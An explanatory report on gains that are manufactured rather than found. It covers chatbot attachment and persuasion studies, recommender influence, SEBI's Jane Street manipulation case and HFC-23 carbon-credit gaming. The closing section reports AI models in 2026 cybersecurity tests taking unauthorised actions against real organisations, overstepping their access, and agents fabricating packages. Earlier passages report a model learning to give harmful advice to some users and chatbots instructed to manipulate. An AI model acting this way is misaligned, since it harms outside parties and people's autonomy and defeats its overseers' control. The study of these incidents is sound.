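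A company might gain from giving its chatbot such a personality. Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the model's ordinary behaviour and 1 is the warmest version. A developer who adjusted the chatbot to maximise any of them would therefore make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28. But they measured people's intentions, not whether people later used or paid for a companion.

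The researchers set the chatbot's personality, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot would learn to create attachment when rewarded for it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that models have become more sociable because developers train them on people's ratings of single conversations. If so, attachment is probably a side effect, because a rating of one conversation can't reward feelings that take weeks to develop. Attachment could be rewarded if a company chose between models by how many people were still using them a month later.

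### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

A chatbot can also be persuasive without having learned that persuasion is rewarded. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence people's decisions about public policy, investments and food supplements. The studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

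The model had hidden instructions to argue for one option. One version of the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt. The other prohibited deceiving people or inventing information. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, people restated their beliefs and decided whether to take an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

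The effects depended on the subject:

- On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more often than the cards did, and more people agreed to sign a petition. They didn't have a significant effect on donations.
- On investments, both versions changed beliefs more often, and more people staked bonus money on the portfolio they had chosen.
- On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. Neither version significantly affected what people did, and the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

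The chatbot used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its policy replies when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8 per cent when they didn't. Yet it was about equally persuasive on policy in both cases, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore a poor way to measure how much a chatbot influences its users. Counting the people who change their minds doesn't measure manipulation either, because the total includes those persuaded by a good argument.

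These studies show that a widely used model can change what people believe and do, at least immediately after a conversation. A model trained to benefit from such changes would be able to cause them. But Gemini was following instructions, and it gained nothing when it succeeded.

### Whether people are choosing for themselves

Sceptics can reply that people mostly get what they choose. In Liu and colleagues' study, liberal and conservative participants picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, whichever lists they saw. Liu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people often reach political videos through links on other websites, and that viewers of extreme channels tend to be subscribers. In another study they cite, automated accounts that had watched extremist videos soon stopped being recommended them after switching to moderate ones.

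Many users also notice when a chatbot is trying to please them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions of flattery and excessive agreement among 54,014 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing bad ideas or compared its answers with those of other models. Many found its praise merely irritating. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, deliberately sought affirmation. About 1.4 per cent of the discussion was about addiction, but this isn't an estimate of how common addiction is, because people who post on such a forum aren't typical users.

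People don't always notice manipulation, however. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 people to compare manipulative and neutral replies in eleven scenarios. Participants readily objected to blatant tactics, such as false claims of authority, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A few recognised the manipulation and preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Galbraith's doubts about purchases also apply to people's choices on a platform that has helped shape their tastes.

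Small average effects suggest that most people are not greatly affected, but they can hide large effects on a few. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to give harmful advice to just 2 per cent of them. If 2 per cent of Liu and colleagues' participants had moved from one end of the opinion scale to the other, the average would have moved by only 0.02, about the smallest effect their most sensitive experiment could reliably detect.

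The trials were also short compared with the years that people spend on these platforms, and multiplying the effect of a few weeks won't give the effect of ten years' use. The accounts that people follow on X might keep influencing them long after seven weeks, and attachment to a chatbot might keep growing. But people might also get bored, as Kirk and colleagues' participants were beginning to, or pick up other influences that cancel the effect.

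### Testing whether the reward caused the change

Researchers outside the companies that run real systems have barely tested the claim that these systems change people because doing so raises the systems' scores. Independent researchers can assign people to different feeds, but they can't retrain a platform's recommender with a different objective. They often don't know exactly what the recommender's score includes, how long its time horizon is, or how engineers chose that version over others. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can also change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

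A platform can't make the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires, but it could train two recommenders on the same records, scoring one on engagement over the next three months and the other on engagement during the current visit only. It could randomly assign each user to one of the two for several months, then give everyone the same feed for a few weeks.

Because everyone would now see the same feed, differences in what the two groups chose would reflect differences in the people. If the users of the long-horizon recommender were also more engaged on this feed, the platform would have gained from how they had changed. If that recommender had consistently changed people in whichever direction made them more engaged, and the other had not, this would be good evidence that the reward caused the changes.

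The platform would have to rule out some innocent explanations. One is a difference in accuracy, so it should compare recommenders that are about equally accurate, as Krueger and colleagues did in their simulations. A long-horizon recommender might also keep people engaged by avoiding clickbait, which most users would welcome. To help distinguish this from manipulation, the platform could ask users before the experiment how they would like their habits to change.

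Platforms' records may already contain some relevant evidence. If a recommender estimates both the immediate clicks and the later engagement from each recommendation, an auditor could use its logs to find when it gave up immediate clicks for more engagement later. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender made this trade when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. A recommender may also choose unpopular items while it is still learning a user's preferences, so the auditor should concentrate on users whose preferences the recommender already predicts well.

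For chatbots, researchers could run a similar experiment without a company's help, because they can train openly available models such as the one Kirk and colleagues used. They could train one copy on ratings people give after a single conversation, and another on whether people come back over the next four weeks. New participants would use one copy or the other while the researchers tracked wanting and liking separately. If people came to want the second copy more while liking it less, and nobody had told it to seek relationships, the reward for bringing people back would be the likely cause. The experiment could make volunteers dependent on a chatbot, so the researchers would need to monitor them closely and plan for ending the trial early.

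## Case reports from markets, payment schemes and AI incidents

Regulators sometimes have to decide whether someone found a gain or manufactured it, and they can rarely run an experiment first. India's securities regulator faces this question about a trading firm, and carbon market officials faced it about chemical plants. People ran the firm and the plants, so these cases are evidence about how institutions deal with manufactured gains rather than about learning agents. The evidence about learning agents comes from a group of incidents from 2026, in which AI models under test acted against real organisations.

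### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty

The Bank Nifty is an index of the share prices of 12 Indian banks. Traders can bet on it with options. A *put* gains value when the index falls, and a *call* gains value when it rises. An option's payoff depends on the index's closing value on the day the option expires.

In July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the US trading firm Jane Street of moving the index to profit from its options. It set out its case in an *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025). The legal website TaxTMI (2025) published long extracts, which go into most detail about 17 January 2024, an expiry day. By SEBI's account, the firm traded in two stages:

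1. Between 9:15 and 11:46, it bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the banks' shares and of futures on them (contracts to trade at a set price later). This supported the index, which made puts cheaper and calls more expensive. Meanwhile the firm bought puts and sold calls, until it stood to gain from a fall in the index as much as someone who had bet 321 billion rupees against it.
2. From 11:49 until the market closed, it sold practically all the shares and futures. The index fell and the options gained value.

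The scheme depends on the options bet being much larger than the shareholding. If the index falls by 1 per cent, an options bet of 321 billion rupees gains about 3.2 billion, while shares worth 43.7 billion lose 0.44 billion. SEBI estimated the day's profit on the expiring options at 6.6 billion rupees. The firm could build such a large bet because far more money goes into the options than into the shares. SEBI put the day's options trading at 353 times the trading in the banks' shares, after adjusting for how much the options respond to the index.

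SEBI also described a simpler pattern, which it called "extended marking the close". On 10 July 2024, the firm held options equivalent to a 442-billion-rupee bet against the index. In the last hour, it sold 28 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures. SEBI said it did this to lower the index's closing value.

SEBI barred Jane Street from the market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains. The order covered 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 (Kansal, 2025, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*). Fortune (2025) put the alleged gains at 570 million dollars, compared with the 4.3 billion dollars the firm had made from trading in India in just over two years.

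### Whether it was arbitrage

Jane Street denies manipulating the index. It told SEBI in 2024 that it made the trades to "remove unwanted delta", where *delta* is the amount a position gains or loses when the index moves. On this account, the firm was doing *arbitrage*, or profiting from a gap between two prices for the same thing. The index had opened about 2 per cent lower on 17 January after weak results from some of the banks, but options implied a higher price, as Mukherjee explained in *Sebi's Jane Street order* (2025). A trader could sell the index through options, where it was expensive, and buy the shares, where it was cheap.

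BasisPoint Insight's *SEBI, Jane Street, And The Arbitrageur's Edge* defends the trades. It argues that the morning purchases were a hedge, which would gain if the index rose and the options lost money, and that the afternoon sales removed the hedge before the options expired. It also argues that the firm traded aggressively because an arbitrageur has to complete both halves of the trade before the price gap closes.

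This explains the direction of the trades better than their sizes. By SEBI's figures, the shares and futures hedged only about 14 per cent of the options position. The remaining 277 billion rupees was a bet that the index would fall. Jane Street may have expected a fall for good reasons, and betting on one is legal. But with a bet of that size, it would also gain if its own sales caused the fall.

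The day's profit could therefore include both found gains, from a morning price gap that would have existed without Jane Street, and manufactured gains, from any fall its selling caused. The 48.4 billion rupee figure doesn't separate the two. SEBI also declined to deduct the firm's losses on the shares, citing an earlier ruling that people who break securities law can't offset their expenses or losses.

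### Where the case stands

Jane Street deposited the money under protest, and SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that the trading ban ended once the firm complied. The firm hadn't resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle.

The firm then asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to order SEBI to release more documents. Its lawyer argued that two earlier surveillance reports, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by a SEBI department, had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes the January day but not the July one.

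SEBI replied that it had already released everything it relied on and that the case was still under investigation. On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The order's findings remain provisional, and nobody has yet ruled on whether the firm manipulated the index.

### Judging a trader that has no stated intent

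SEBI's reasoning combines three tests for manipulation: whether the price was artificial, whether the trader intended to move it, and whether the trades had any other purpose. Each test works differently when the trader is a learning system.

A price is *artificial* if someone's trading has moved it away from where ordinary supply and demand would have set it. This test doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so it applies equally to people and programs. But it requires an estimate of what the price would otherwise have been. SEBI compared each of Jane Street's trades with the last price before it and added up the differences. It calculated that in the last hour of 10 July, the firm's trades in futures on the banks' shares had pushed the index down by 1,109 points, while everyone else's had pushed it up by 1,183.

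These figures imply a net rise of 74 points during an hour in which the firm was supposedly forcing the index down. Futures on the index also rose slightly over the hour, from 52,283 to 52,312. This fits what Jane Street's lawyer told the tribunal, that the index stocks rose when the firm sold. SEBI can answer that the stocks would have risen further without those sales. Adding up price changes can't settle this, because some other traders may have been buying only because Jane Street's sales had made the shares cheaper.

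Intent is harder to establish for a learning system. SEBI inferred Jane Street's intent from the pattern of its trades, on the balance of probabilities. With a human trader, investigators can also look for messages or question colleagues. Mizuta's simulated trader found a pump-and-dump strategy that its builder hadn't asked for, so a test that requires intent might clear both the simulated trader and its builder.

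Regulators can instead ask what the people in charge knew. People who keep running a program after a warning about what it does can't easily claim ignorance, but only if the warning was clear. In February 2025, the National Stock Exchange cautioned Jane Street about its large positions. The firm stopped trading for a few weeks and then resumed. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street to SAT* (2026), the firm's lawyer said that nobody had explained what "large" meant, although a SEBI team had used a limit of 5 billion rupees in its own report.

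Asking whether the trades have *a purpose of their own* looks like a more promising test for learning systems. SEBI calculated that Jane Street lost 2 billion rupees on the banks' shares and futures over 15 days, and argued that such trades made little economic sense except as a way to move the index. However, hedges often lose money too, and there can still be a good reason to make them, just as a homeowner has a good reason to buy fire insurance despite losing the premium in most years.

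A better version of the test would check whether the trades would still be worth making if they had no effect on prices, as in Mizuta's backtest. A hedge would still reduce the trader's risk, but purchases meant to push up the index would achieve nothing. Investigators can't rerun a human trader's morning under those conditions, but they could rerun a trading program if the firm had kept a copy. A program trained to pass this test might learn to choose trades that move the price but are also slightly useful in themselves.

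### Limiting the size of the bet

SEBI also introduced a rule that it can enforce without deciding what a trader intended. From October 2025, it limited each trader's net intraday position in index options to the equivalent of 50 billion rupees. Bloomberg Law's *India Tightens Options Rules Again After Jane Street Saga* (2025) notes that there was previously no intraday limit. Exchanges check positions at random at least four times a day, including once near the close, according to Global Trading's *SEBI caps positions at a tenth of Jane Street's trades*.

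The limit reduces the reward for moving the index without forbidding any particular trade. A 1 per cent fall in the index would have earned Jane Street about 4.4 billion rupees on the position it held on 10 July, but would earn only 0.5 billion on the largest position now allowed. That may still be enough to cover the cost of manipulation, since the losses that SEBI attributed to the firm's share and futures trades average about 0.13 billion rupees a day.

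The limit applies only to index options, so a trader can also move to a market it doesn't cover. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related companies of distorting futures prices to profit from options on smaller, less heavily traded stocks, according to The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). India also bars foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling shares within the same day. According to SEBI's Jane Street order, the group made its same-day share trades through an Indian company, and setting up that company appeared to have let the group get around the ban.

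The case is poor evidence of how common such trading is. SEBI started investigating after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret strategy for Indian options. Without the lawsuit, SEBI might have noticed the trading much later. SEBI then ranked trading days by how much the firm had made on Bank Nifty options and looked for expiry days among the top 30. Picking the most profitable days is a sensible way to look for manipulation, but it can't show how the firm traded on a typical day.

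### Paying plants to destroy a waste gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant also used to make non-stick coatings, produce a waste gas called HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that destroyed a tonne could earn 11,700 carbon credits, which it could sell to companies or governments that wanted to emit more.

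At 10 dollars a credit, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 would bring in 117,000 dollars, far more than it costs to burn the gas. A plant could therefore profit from making more of this waste, either by producing more HCFC-22 than its customers needed or by running the process less carefully so that each tonne of HCFC-22 came with more HFC-23.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined projects that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), both powerful greenhouse gases. Every project in Russia increased its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra gas. Higher demand for the plants' products could explain the increase only if it reached all the projects just as the extra credits became available. Because the study covered every project,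 not just suspicious ones, it also gives some idea of how often plants responded to this incentive, at least in one country with few projects.

The Clean Development Mechanism, which issued credits for projects in developing countries, had tried to prevent this by capping how much HFC-23 could earn credits. It based the cap on the plant's past HCFC-22 production and the waste that came with it, and allowed at most 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. In 2011, it lowered that limit to 1 tonne.

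The table shows why the level matters. It gives the annual credit income of an imaginary plant that used to make 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, with credits at 10 dollars each.

| How the plant runs | HFC-23 destroyed | No cap | Cap of 3 per cent | Cap of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully, with 1.5 per cent waste | 150 tonnes | $17.6 million | $17.6 million | $11.7 million |
| Carelessly, with 3 per cent waste | 300 tonnes | $35.1 million | $35.1 million | $11.7 million |
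| Carelessly, making half as much HCFC-22 again | 450 tonnes | $52.7 million | $35.1 million | $11.7 million |

The 3 per cent cap removes the reward for overproducing HCFC-22, but the plant can still double its income by running carelessly. The 1 per cent cap removes both rewards because even a careful plant produces more waste than the cap allows.

The extra credits also harm the climate. Suppose the plant would have released 150 tonnes of HFC-23 without the scheme. Under the 3 per cent cap, it can make 300 tonnes, destroy them all, and sell credits for 3.51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, although it has prevented only half that amount. If the buyers use all the credits, total emissions are 1.76 million tonnes higher than without the scheme.

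The cap acts as an inaction baseline. A plant can't raise it by making more waste later, but officials may set it at the wrong level. If it is too high, the plant can profit by making extra waste up to the cap. If it is too low, the plant earns nothing for destroying the waste above the cap and may release it unless the law forbids this. In the example, the 1 per cent cap leaves 50 tonnes uncredited even when the plant runs carefully.

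Governments later relied less on payments. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires its members to ensure that plants destroy the gas as far as practicable. This rule resembles rewarding a robot for a clean floor, because a plant gains nothing by making more of a gas that it must destroy at its own expense.

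### AI models that acted outside their tests

In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real organisations and software projects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four such incidents in September. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed others from its own testing in its *Incident Report*, and published a follow-up in October about why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had acted as it did.

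In the most serious case each organisation described, a model tried to create an opening its task seemed to require. In some of the other incidents, a model only used access that was already available.

These cases are closer to manufacturing opportunities than to exploiting an existing flaw, but they don't show that training had rewarded the models for this behaviour. Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5's reasoning about whether its surroundings were real was biased, and found no single cause in its training. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had set up its tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. Matter's software agents were in a similar position when they fabricated packages they couldn't obtain.

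AISI said it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. Anthropic has since added a test with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks, and strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments.

The number of known incidents is weak evidence of how readily the models behave this way. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by two models and knew of no real-world harm. Anthropic reported in July that it had found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. That review missed some runs, including one that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

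The four incidents in 481 million records may have been rare mainly because the circumstances were rare, since most of those records presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the most serious incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, although they always said first that they thought the situation was simulated.
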